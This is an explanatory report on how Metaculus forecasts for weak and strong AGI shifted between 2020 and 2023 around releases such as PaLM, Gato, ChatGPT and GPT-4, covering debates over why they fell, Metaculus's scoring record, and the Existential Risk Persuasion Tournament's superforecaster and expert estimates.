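# How AGI forecasts moved around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4

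## What Metaculus asked about AGI, and how its dates moved from 2020 to 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. There is no agreed test for it, so forecasters first have to pick a definition, and their choice can shift the forecast date by ten years or more.

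One of the best-known running forecasts of AGI comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities for future events. It has two main AGI questions, one with easier tests than the other. Between early 2022 and spring 2023, the expected date came about 17 years closer on the easier question and about 26 years closer on the harder one. Most of that change came in the spring and early summer of 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and the language model GPT-4 (14 March 2023), so the releases can explain only part of it. Commentators have since argued over whether Metaculus forecasters were responding to news, catching up late or following each other. In a separate tournament that closed in October 2022, forecasters with proven records expected much later dates.

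### How Metaculus arrives at a date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Its users enter probabilities, and the site scores them once the question is settled, which may take decades for a question about AGI. Metaculus is not a prediction market, though people often call it one. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares with real or play money, and the price serves as the probability.

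When a question asks for the date of an event, each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into the community prediction, giving more weight to recent ones. The headline figure is the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened according to the combined forecast. Users can see this figure while they make their own forecasts, unless they choose to hide it.

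Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones. It orders its users' current forecasts from oldest to newest, numbers them n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and weights each in proportion to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. The easier AGI question had 354 forecasts in April 2022, so the newest 60 made up a little over four-fifths of the total weight. The newest forecasts include recent revisions by earlier forecasters as well as forecasts from newcomers. A few dozen people forecasting in one busy week can therefore move the date a long way, while a forecast made in 2020 and never updated has very little effect.

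A modest change of opinion can also move a median date like this by many years if the forecast gives each year around it only a small probability. Suppose a forecast puts about 1% on each year from 2033 to 2042, with the median at 2042. Moving nine percentage points of probability from after 2042 to before 2033 makes the median nine years earlier, at 2033.

### The weak AGI question

Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on 18 January 2020. It asks for the date on which someone publicly describes a single software system that can do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. In the wording that Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, the system must:

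- pass a Turing test dependably, at the standard needed for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. In a Turing test a judge chats with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve, such as "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
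- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The Turing test is probably the hardest of these. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 7 May 2023, argues this because only this test pits the machine against someone looking for its weak points. The finals of the old Loebner contest had four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win the silver prize. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then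 ended the contest, so a system can now only pass an equivalent test.

All four abilities also have to belong to one system, not a bundle of specialised programs, and the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. One forecaster, David Johnston, wrote in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that his main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system.

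A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could pass. If the case is contentious, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

Metaculus has since removed the limit of ten SAT exams, which fit poorly with language models trained on much of the public web. Its administrators also explained that they read the Loebner clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Metaculus allows clarifications to open questions but warns that they can hurt people who forecast based on the old wording. The exam limit was still in the text in March 2023, so its removal cannot explain the shift to earlier dates up to then.

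In April 2022, Ryan Carey replied to a forum post about the question. He called the question's four tests "four tasks that are already almost solved" and pointed out that a system could pass them all without being able to automate all human work.

### The strong AGI question

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. Its tests need only be ones that "at least some humans" can pass. The prediction market site Manifold copied the question's criteria into its own market of the same name, and they are as follows.

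The Turing test is adversarial and lasts two hours. The judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system also needs enough general robotic ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable hardware and instructions written for humans. The third requirement is a test of knowledge that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The system must score at least 75% in every subject and average 90% overall, which few people could do. Last, it has to solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection, and only its first answer to each one counts.

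The single-system rule applies here too. One successful run is enough for the Turing test and for the model car. The question resolves on a full demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of its author and two experts, whichever comes first.

Unlike the weak question, the strong question includes a robotics test. Even a very good language model cannot pass that test without a robotic body, so news about chatbots is less directly relevant to the strong question.

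### The readings and how to date them

Several people recorded the medians as they changed, most diligently the blogger Bill Benzon. On 18 April 2022, Scott Alexander's forecasting column *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported a sudden fall in the median for the weak question. Benzon responded the next day with *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and kept adding new medians at the end of the post. He reprinted the log on 9 December in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022).

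Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for both questions as of 31 October 2022. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives them as of 24 March 2023, rounded, as its title suggests. It adds that the dates refer to when a system becomes publicly known, not when it first exists.

An earlier post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), reported on 12 April 2022 that Metaculus expected "the first AGI" in 2036. A commenter, Greg Colbourn, added that the median had reached 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. These figures almost certainly come from the weak question, because Alexander gives a date of 2033 for that question in 2020, and the strong one was open for only the last nine days of August 2020.

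The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is undated, but it most likely appeared in late March or April 2023. It mentions Microsoft researchers who saw a glimpse of AGI in GPT-4, and their paper came out on 22 March 2023. The Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the article on 18 July. A date early in that range is more likely because the article gives the forecast for the weak question as October 2042 "about a year ago", and the median had already dropped to 2036 by 12 April 2022. The article's year-old figures therefore probably date from the first months of 2022. Its figure for early 2020 is weak evidence because only about 20 people had forecast when the question was new, compared with 747 by the time of the article.

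A forecaster later noted that the median for the strong question was 28 June 2036 in July 2022 and 30 July 2043 that September. He called it only "the general AI question", but he must have meant the strong one, because the weak median was near 2029 that summer.

| When | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
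| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Colbourn, under Leong (2022) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Colbourn, under Leong (2022) |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| *29 March to 6 April 2022* | *Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2* | | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong (2022) |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – | Alexander |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | – | Benzon |
| *12 May 2022* | *Gato* | | |
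| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | – | Benzon |
| July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 28 June 2036 | Benzon (weak); a forecaster's note (strong) |
| September 2022 | – | 30 July 2043 | a forecaster's note |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT* | | |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – | Benzon |
| *14 March 2023* | *GPT-4* | | |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong (2023) |
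| Probably late March or April 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

### The weak question fell mostly before ChatGPT

Between early 2022 and 19 June 2022, the weak median moved almost 14 years earlier. The first part of the drop followed three announcements made within nine days. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, announced the language model Chinchilla with a paper arguing that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power. Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reports that Metaculus timelines shortened by about a decade in spring 2022, and links the change to breakthroughs that came faster than many had anticipated.

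Alexander called the drop in the median the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history, but he also noticed that the median had stood at 2033 once before, in 2020. By late April 2022, after a long drift towards later dates, the median was roughly back where it had been in August 2020. The crowd had also changed, with the number of forecasters growing from 284 to 354 in the month before 12 April.

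The date later moved from 2032 to 2029, a range it had not reached before, sometime between 21 April and 19 June. Benzon took no readings between those dates. The obvious candidate for the cause is Gato, a DeepMind system in which one network could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gato was directly relevant to the question's single-system requirement. Johnston said that his forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that Gato moved his to 2026. He is only one forecaster, and he said he tended to defer somewhat to the community, but his reason fits the wording of the question unusually well.

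Nine days after ChatGPT came out, Benzon looked up the weak question again, wondering whether the release had moved the forecast, and concluded, "If so, not by much." He had not checked since July, so he could not separate ChatGPT's effect from earlier changes using his own log. The reading of 31 October is a better baseline. It gives only the year 2028, so the median fell by between two and fourteen months in the following six weeks, and some of that fall may have come before the release.

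A larger move followed over the winter, when the median fell from October 2027 to about mid-2025. That is far fewer calendar years than the fall in spring 2022, but a median of 2027 has much less room to fall than one of 2042. The spring and early summer of 2022 cut the remaining wait by two-thirds, from about 20 years to six and a half. The winter cut it by more than half, from nearly five years to a little over two. The earlier fall is still larger in proportion, but the gap is much smaller. The table has no reading between 9 December and 24 March, so it cannot separate the effect of GPT-4 from the slower effect of millions of people trying ChatGPT.

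### The strong question and the argument over its turning point

The forecast for the strong question moved later and less smoothly. It also dropped steeply in the first half of 2022, from mid-2057 to mid-2036, but then rose by seven years in about two months. It fell from 2040 at the end of October to about 2033 by 24 March 2023 and to October 2031 in The Decoder's article, a drop of seven to nine years across the two OpenAI releases. Measured from July 2022 instead of October, the fall to 24 March is only about three years.

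The forecasts for the two questions were also somewhat inconsistent. In a comment on Leong's March 2023 post, Christopher King pointed to another Metaculus question, where the community expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) 42.6 months after weak AGI. A superintelligence should be able to pass the strong question's tests, so the strong date should have fallen within those 42.6 months, but the weak and strong medians were about eight years apart. When another commenter attributed the mismatch to different criteria, King replied that the criteria themselves implied that strong AGI would come no later than superintelligence.

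In the same thread, a commenter called Gabe M plotted the whole history of the strong question and fitted a straight line. The median had been falling by 5.5 years per calendar year, and at that rate the forecast date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that the plot was really an upside-down V, with the date drifting later all through 2021 and then dropping "like a stone". He was puzzled that the peak came around December 2021. A break in February 2022 or later would have suggested Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato or DALL-E 2 as the cause, but he could remember nothing pivotal from December. Gabe M then refitted the line to the data from 2022 onwards. The slope steepened to 16 years per year, and the projected arrival of AGI moved up to 31 October 2023.

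Another commenter, dsj, thought that much of the apparent pattern depended on the choice of model. He said the same points could show one very steep update in early 2022, followed by a flat or gently falling stretch with a lot of noise. He also doubted that anyone could identify the month of the break, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. If something did happen around December, he suggested, it might have been the growing attention to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step.

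The stronger argument about the month is dsj's. A sloping line fitted through a sudden drop starts falling before the drop, so a sharp drop in April can easily look like a trend that began in December. The forecast also rebounded by seven years within one summer, which makes any straight line through 2022 hard to justify. His claim that the forecast was flat for a stretch is less convincing. It describes July 2022 to March 2023 tolerably well, but from September the recorded medians were 2043, 2040, 2033 and 2031, and a fall of twelve years in about seven months is a lot to attribute to noise.

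## Did the falling dates carry information? The competing readings

Noise cannot explain falls this large. Forecasters may have learned something new, they may have taken in something they could have known years earlier, or the group of forecasters may have changed. People argued for all three explanations at the time, and more than one can be true.

### What forecasters learned in 2022

Leong treated the April 2022 drop as informative. He attributed it to recent papers and urged people working on AI safety to speed up in case AGI came soon. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) quotes several Metaculus users who gave similar reasons for changing their forecasts. TryingToPredictFuture concluded from the PaLM paper that Google could now turn money into better AI almost automatically, without waiting for breakthroughs in theory. Tenobrus said earlier papers had already suggested a scaling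 law, a regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and how well it performs. The new results showed the pattern continuing. Tenobrus granted that this was predictable but said such results "still remove uncertainty".

Johnston had a more specific reason for bringing his date forward, which was that Gato combined language tasks and game playing in one system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI, objected under Jotto999's post that Gato only assembled parts that researchers had already published. That is a fair objection to anyone who was surprised by what Gato could do, but Johnston had doubted that anyone would assemble the parts at all. If nobody had, the question might have stayed open long after a determined team could have settled it. His reason has much less bearing on when AI will match people across the full range of tasks.

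Surveys of AI researchers give a rough check from a different population. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks people who publish in leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The last survey invited researchers from six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave answers very similar to the full sample's, so the wider sample probably does not explain the change.

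The timing of the researchers' shift fits ChatGPT and GPT-4 better than it fits the papers that moved Metaculus. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in summer 2022, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, and found a date only one year earlier than in 2016. By then Metaculus's weak median had dropped by almost 14 years. Either Metaculus forecasters saw the importance of those papers sooner than most researchers did, or they overreacted and later releases happened to support their forecasts. By October 2023 the researchers had also been exposed to the same publicity as the Metaculus forecasters, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

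ChatGPT does seem to have given the surveyed researchers new information. Alexander reports that judges credited it with five of the survey's milestones, about three months after respondents had put those milestones four to ten years away. However, the same respondents did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although the judges agreed that the program Pluribus had reached that standard in 2019. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of its arrival by set years put it 34 years away. Both figures are below the 2022 survey's 37 years, so the direction of the change seems more reliable than any of the dates.

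### Whether the forecast was a fire alarm

In March 2023 Leong asked whether the new Metaculus dates might be the "fire alarm" for AGI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses an experiment in which students encountered signs of a fire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those in groups hesitated, which Yudkowsky attributes to fear of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. In a passage that Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces, he adds that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, and he argued that nothing would do this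 for AGI.

Ben Pace replied to Leong that the forecast was obviously not a fire alarm, since most governments did not know Metaculus existed. Another commenter, Akram Choudhary, objected that an alarm keeps buzzing even if everyone in the room is deaf. Pace answered that the analogy was specifically about the effect on people. Pace is right about what the term means, but Choudhary has a point about evidence, because a forecast can be accurate even if nobody acts on it. Lech Mazur suggested that governments might be more likely to notice an April 2023 YouGov poll in which 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Such a poll is closer to Yudkowsky's idea, since people can learn from it what others think, but it does not help predict when AGI will arrive.

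### Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters were late

In two public comments that Jotto999 quotes, Yudkowsky said that neither the April drop nor the May one had moved him. On 18 April 2022, he complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views he had reached six years earlier. He wondered whether Metaculus would do better if it tried to predict its own forecast three years later. On 12 May, the day of the Gato announcement, he wrote that people had waited for "an obvious whack on the head" before reaching conclusions they could have worked out for themselves.

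There is a rule of probability behind the complaint. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that she will soon see results that lead her to give a 50% chance of AGI by 2032. If the results do not come, she will give 10%. Her probability today should then be

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42.$$

If she says 20% today, she is leaving out something she already believes. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. She can expect it to rise more often than it falls only if the falls are bigger. In this example, an 80% chance of gaining 8 percentage points balances a 20% chance of losing 32.

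The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to small probabilities when writing about AI risk in May 2023. Nobody should be more than 50% sure that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% sure that it will grow tenfold. A forecaster who gives something a 10% probability would contradict herself if she also saw a 60% chance of later raising it to 20%, because that possibility alone would make the average of her possible future probabilities at least 12%.

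Some evidence suggests that Metaculus forecasters could have updated sooner. Zack M. Davis, replying to Jotto999, thought Yudkowsky had accepted that deep learning worked once the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, whereas Metaculus forecasters had needed DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato. TemetNosce, a top-100 Metaculus forecaster, said the community had been "wildly out of line" with progress in the field. In February 2020, when the weak median was around 2050, the journalist Karen Hao reported, in an article excerpted on Benzon's blog New Savanna (2022), that half of OpenAI's staff bet on AGI within 15 years. But those employees had their own idea of what AGI meant, and people who join such a company are likely to be optimistic about its goal.

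The coherence rule applies to probabilities, but Metaculus's headline figure is a median date, so its fall is weaker evidence of incoherence than it might seem. The forecaster in the example gives 42% by 2032 today, so her median is later than 2032. There is an 80% chance that it will soon move earlier, to 2032, and she can know this in advance without inconsistency because there is also a 20% chance that it will move much later. Coherent forecasters can therefore produce a run of falling medians, although the longer the run lasts, the less likely that becomes.

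The Metaculus medians did not fall steadily. Yudkowsky claimed his April comment as a successful advance prediction, because the forecast moved about as far again within a month. A commenter called artifex replied that almost any Metaculus user would have predicted a five-year drop at some point in three years. He put the chance of such a drop in the median for the general AI question at 80%, and the chance of a five-year rise at 85%. Both had happened by the time he returned to the thread. The median had rebounded in the summer of 2022 and then fallen back to March 2038. The weak median had risen even more before that, by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021. Alexander thinks forecasters overreacted to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and then put the years back "for approximately no reason". These reversals make it hard to believe that anyone could have predicted the next move,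 but Yudkowsky's broader view that all the dates were too late could still be right.

Jotto999 objects that Yudkowsky never made a forecast that anyone could score. To earn credit, he argues, a forecaster has to commit beforehand to numerical probabilities for clearly defined events, and do it often enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had said only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He refused to name years partly because he feared that putting numbers on his intuitions would make them worse. His phrase fits 2030 and 2040 equally well. If he meant 2040, the weak median had already fallen to an earlier year than his by June 2022.

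Rob Bensinger argued that Yudkowsky deserved a little credit for saying "well before 2050" before a Metaculus date moved from 2052 to 2035. Yudkowsky also made one relevant bet, with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's figure by only two to one. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise.

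An anonymous commenter on Leong's March 2023 post excused changing forecasts late by arguing that, before the public could use these systems, news about AGI sounded much like the hype around IBM's Watson, and outsiders had no good way to tell them apart. This fits the forecast changes in the winter after ChatGPT. It fits those of spring 2022 less well, because forecasters were then responding to papers about systems that most of them could not try.

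Kokotajlo's explanation, which Alexander quotes, seems the most plausible, and it gives a role to both news and delay. He said people often change their forecasts because they think the arguments through again, and that they tend to do so around big announcements because everyone is discussing the subject then. When he returned to the question in April and May 2022, he had not forecast on it for two years, and his new date came more from building models than from anything he had just read.

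### Who was doing the forecasting

At the start of April 2022, Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong that he had become extremely pessimistic and expected AI to kill probably everyone, relatively soon. Many Metaculus AI forecasters read LessWrong. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, without new evidence. He noted that the post contained little new information about dates, but that its emotional framing had strongly affected people, including him. An earlier debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano had shifted a related Metaculus forecast by a few percentage points.

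The crowd was also growing, from 284 forecasters to 354 in a month. Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's April post, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with earlier dates had joined them. The median of 354 forecasts is at about number 177 in order of date. If all 70 newcomers gave earlier dates than everyone in the old group, that would be number 107 of the old group's 284 forecasts. The median would then move from the old group's 50th percentile to about its 38th without any existing forecaster changing their date. In a group whose dates are spread over several decades, that could easily be a few years.

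Metaculus gives extra weight to recent forecasts, which makes the newcomers' possible effect on the median much larger. The newest 70 of 354 forecasts carry about seven-eighths of the total weight. If newcomers had made all 70 and all gave earlier dates than everyone else, the median would fall within the newcomers' own range. But some of the newest forecasts were revisions by existing forecasters such as Kokotajlo.

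New arrivals could therefore have produced the whole April drop, but only the breakdown Halperin asked for would show whether they did. Even if they did, they may have been well informed. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, noticed that about 60 people had joined within a few days and could not decide whether they were responding thoughtfully to the papers or panicking with the crowd. If excitement alone had caused the drop, the date should have drifted back as the excitement faded. The strong median did rebound that summer, but the weak one stayed near 2029 and then fell further.

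Self-selection is a more lasting problem. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who choose AGI are probably more likely than most to think it is close. They earn no money for being right and may wait decades to be scored. In a tournament that same year, forecasters with proven records on other subjects expected AGI much later.

Under Leong's March 2023 post, Erich Grunewald pointed out that the weak question's date is a forecast of when AI will pass its specific tests, whatever people may think of when they hear "AGI". David Mathers added that the tests matter little in themselves and are only meant as proxies for the abilities people care about. Alexander is less concerned, because the weak and strong medians mostly moved together, which suggests that they reflected AI progress in general. But we would also expect them to move together if forecasters were not reading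 the tests closely, since the strong question's robotics test should have made its median respond less to news about language models.

### Metaculus's defence of its record

In March 2023 a critic described Metaculus's accuracy on AI questions as close to chance. Metaculus responded on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), which scored the community prediction on all 152 of the site's settled AI questions.

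For the 64 yes-or-no questions, it used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The community prediction averaged 0.207, slightly better than answering 50% every time. A forecaster would get about the same score by saying 71% or 29% on every question and being right 71% of the time.

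The other 88 questions had a number or a date as the answer. For these Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. It rescales the range of possible answers to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$\int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the answer is at most $x$, and $y$ is the true answer. The second term is 1 once $x$ reaches the true answer and 0 before that. In effect the formula asks "will the answer be below $x$?" for every possible $x$ and averages the Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range. Metaculus calculated that luck would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times.

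These results answer the charge that the forecasts were worthless. They cannot show that a date decades away is right. Most of the questions were about much nearer events, and Metaculus's accuracy on AI falls off quickly with distance. Vasco Grilo worked out the community prediction's Brier scores at different times before each question was settled and posted them under Leong's March article:

| Time before settlement | Score on AI questions | Number of AI questions | Score on all questions |
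|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 46 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 0.205 | 40 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 0.240 | 21 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 0.254 | 13 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 0.292 | 1 | 0.133 |

On 13 AI questions, the Metaculus community's forecasts a year ahead were no more accurate than always answering 50%. The sample is small, and another Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, did better on the same questions, scoring 0.107. But the AGI dates that people quoted were community predictions, and they were for events much more than a year away.

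An even spread is also an easy baseline to beat on a question like this one. The weak question accepts dates from March 2020 to January 2200. On a linear scale, where lower scores are better, a forecaster who was certain of 2060 when the right answer was 2040 would be 20 years out but would still comfortably beat the even spread, scoring about 0.11 against about 0.23. Metaculus says that a good record across its AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

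Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, looked separately at a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. It used a log score, which rewards forecasters for putting high probability close to the true answer, so higher is better here. The tournament's average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's settled questions with continuous answers. AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects, which is another reason not to judge Metaculus's AGI dates by the site's general reputation.

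### Extrapolating the forecast itself

Gabe M's two trend lines extrapolated a steady fall in the strong median. In March 2023 the median date was about ten years away. On the steeper line, it moved 16 years earlier with each year that passed, so the gap shrank by 17 years per year and would close in about seven months, in October 2023. The shallower line gave October 2025.

Both dates passed with the question still open. In 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030 for strong AGI and 3 September 2027 for weak AGI. The lines measured how fast people had been changing their minds, which need not match how fast AI was improving. Extending them also meant rejecting the forecasts they were fitted to. The steeper line gave a date of October 2023 for AGI, but the forecasts behind it had a median of about 2033. If the forecasters had trusted the trend, they would have moved their dates at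 once, leaving no slope to extend. Instead the fall slowed sharply, and the median for strong AGI took more than three years to move from about 2033 to late 2030.

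## Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists and superforecasters, offered them rewards, and asked them questions similar to Metaculus's. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project. Participants debated disasters that could kill much or all of humanity, and they also forecast when advanced AI would arrive.

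### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two counts the other way round, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered a single question. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general.

In four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team summarized its members' main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts.

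Scoring was harder because some outcomes won't be known until 2100. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for distant ones. For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were to the actual forecasts.

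Suppose a participant puts the chance of some disaster at 10%, but guesses that the typical superforecaster will say 1% and the typical expert 5%. The institute can score both guesses as soon as the tournament ends, but it doesn't score the participant's own 10%, so the method gives people only an indirect reason to get their own forecast right. Some evidence suggests that people who do well on this measure also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same holds over decades.

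### When each group expected advanced AI

The tournament's question about "advanced AI" asked when a single system would be able to pass four tests. It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems from the APPS collection, and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Another question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists by a given year.

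The table gives the median answers that Hadshar reports, with the number of respondents in brackets. "AI experts" includes only participants who specialised in AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 87% (5) |
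| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% (88) | 12% (30) |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) |

Far fewer people answered the questions about timing than the ones about risk. Only five AI experts answered the 2030 question, so their median of 9% is just the middle person's answer and weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed. The 12 to 15 experts from all fields who answered gave 3%. The AI experts' date for advanced AI, 2046, is a little more reliable because the wider group of 23 or 24 experts gave the same date. Superforecasters and AI experts were both very unsure of their dates. The typical superforecaster gave a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the typical AI expert gave one of 2029 to 2100.

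Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, when the Metaculus median was 2028 for the weak AGI question and 2040 for the strong one. The tournament's criteria were roughly between the two in difficulty. They were harder than the weak question's and left out the strong question's robotics test, though they included Montezuma's Revenge, which the strong question does not. The Metaculus community would therefore probably have given a date between 2028 and 2040 for the tournament's question. The superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later than any date in that range, and even the AI experts' date was six years later than Metaculus's date for the strong question.

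The superforecasters had seen the news that moved Metaculus forecasts that spring. Team summaries mention Gato, PaLM and DALL-E 2, and one notes that the weak AGI median had come six years closer during the year. Another passage compares the tournament's question with Metaculus's strong AGI question, which then stood at 2043. The tournament's question was easier, so Metaculus would presumably give it an earlier date, but the team thought the Metaculus community was underestimating how hard it is for one system to generalise across several tasks. Some of the team's members preferred to defer to Metaculus because of its track record.

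Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so the participants had seen neither it nor GPT-4. The forecasts were almost nine months old when the institute published the results in July 2023. The tournament's forecast of 2060 was about 28 years later than the October 2031 date that The Decoder had reported for Metaculus's strong question. The gap had been 20 years when the tournament closed, and it grew because the Metaculus forecast then moved earlier.

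### How far the wording moved the answers

From November 2022 to February 2023, the institute surveyed participants again with a stricter definition of AGI, which required cheap AI systems that could completely replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who replied put the chance of such AGI by 2070 at 13%, and 23 AI experts put it at 20%.

These numbers are surprisingly low for people who had just forecast advanced AI by 2060 or 2046. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070, more than three times their survey answer. Some of the difference may come from who was answering, since only about 30 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

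Two comparisons within the survey avoid most of these problems. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years cannot explain differences this large. Superforecasters also gave a 3.75% chance that world output would exceed every earlier year's by more than 15% in some year up to 2070. They gave the same event a 3% chance by 2100, although a later deadline cannot make an event less likely.

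ChatGPT was released while the survey was open. The survey's questions differed from the tournament's, so it cannot show whether the release changed anyone's mind. It does show that superforecasters' date for AGI can easily shift by decades depending on the definition, so the 20-year gap with Metaculus is only a rough figure.

### Extinction and catastrophe

The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from AI by 2030, it was 200 times as high (0.02% compared with 0.0001%). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls the AI figures for 2100 as 6% and 1%, but those are the two groups' medians for extinction from all causes.

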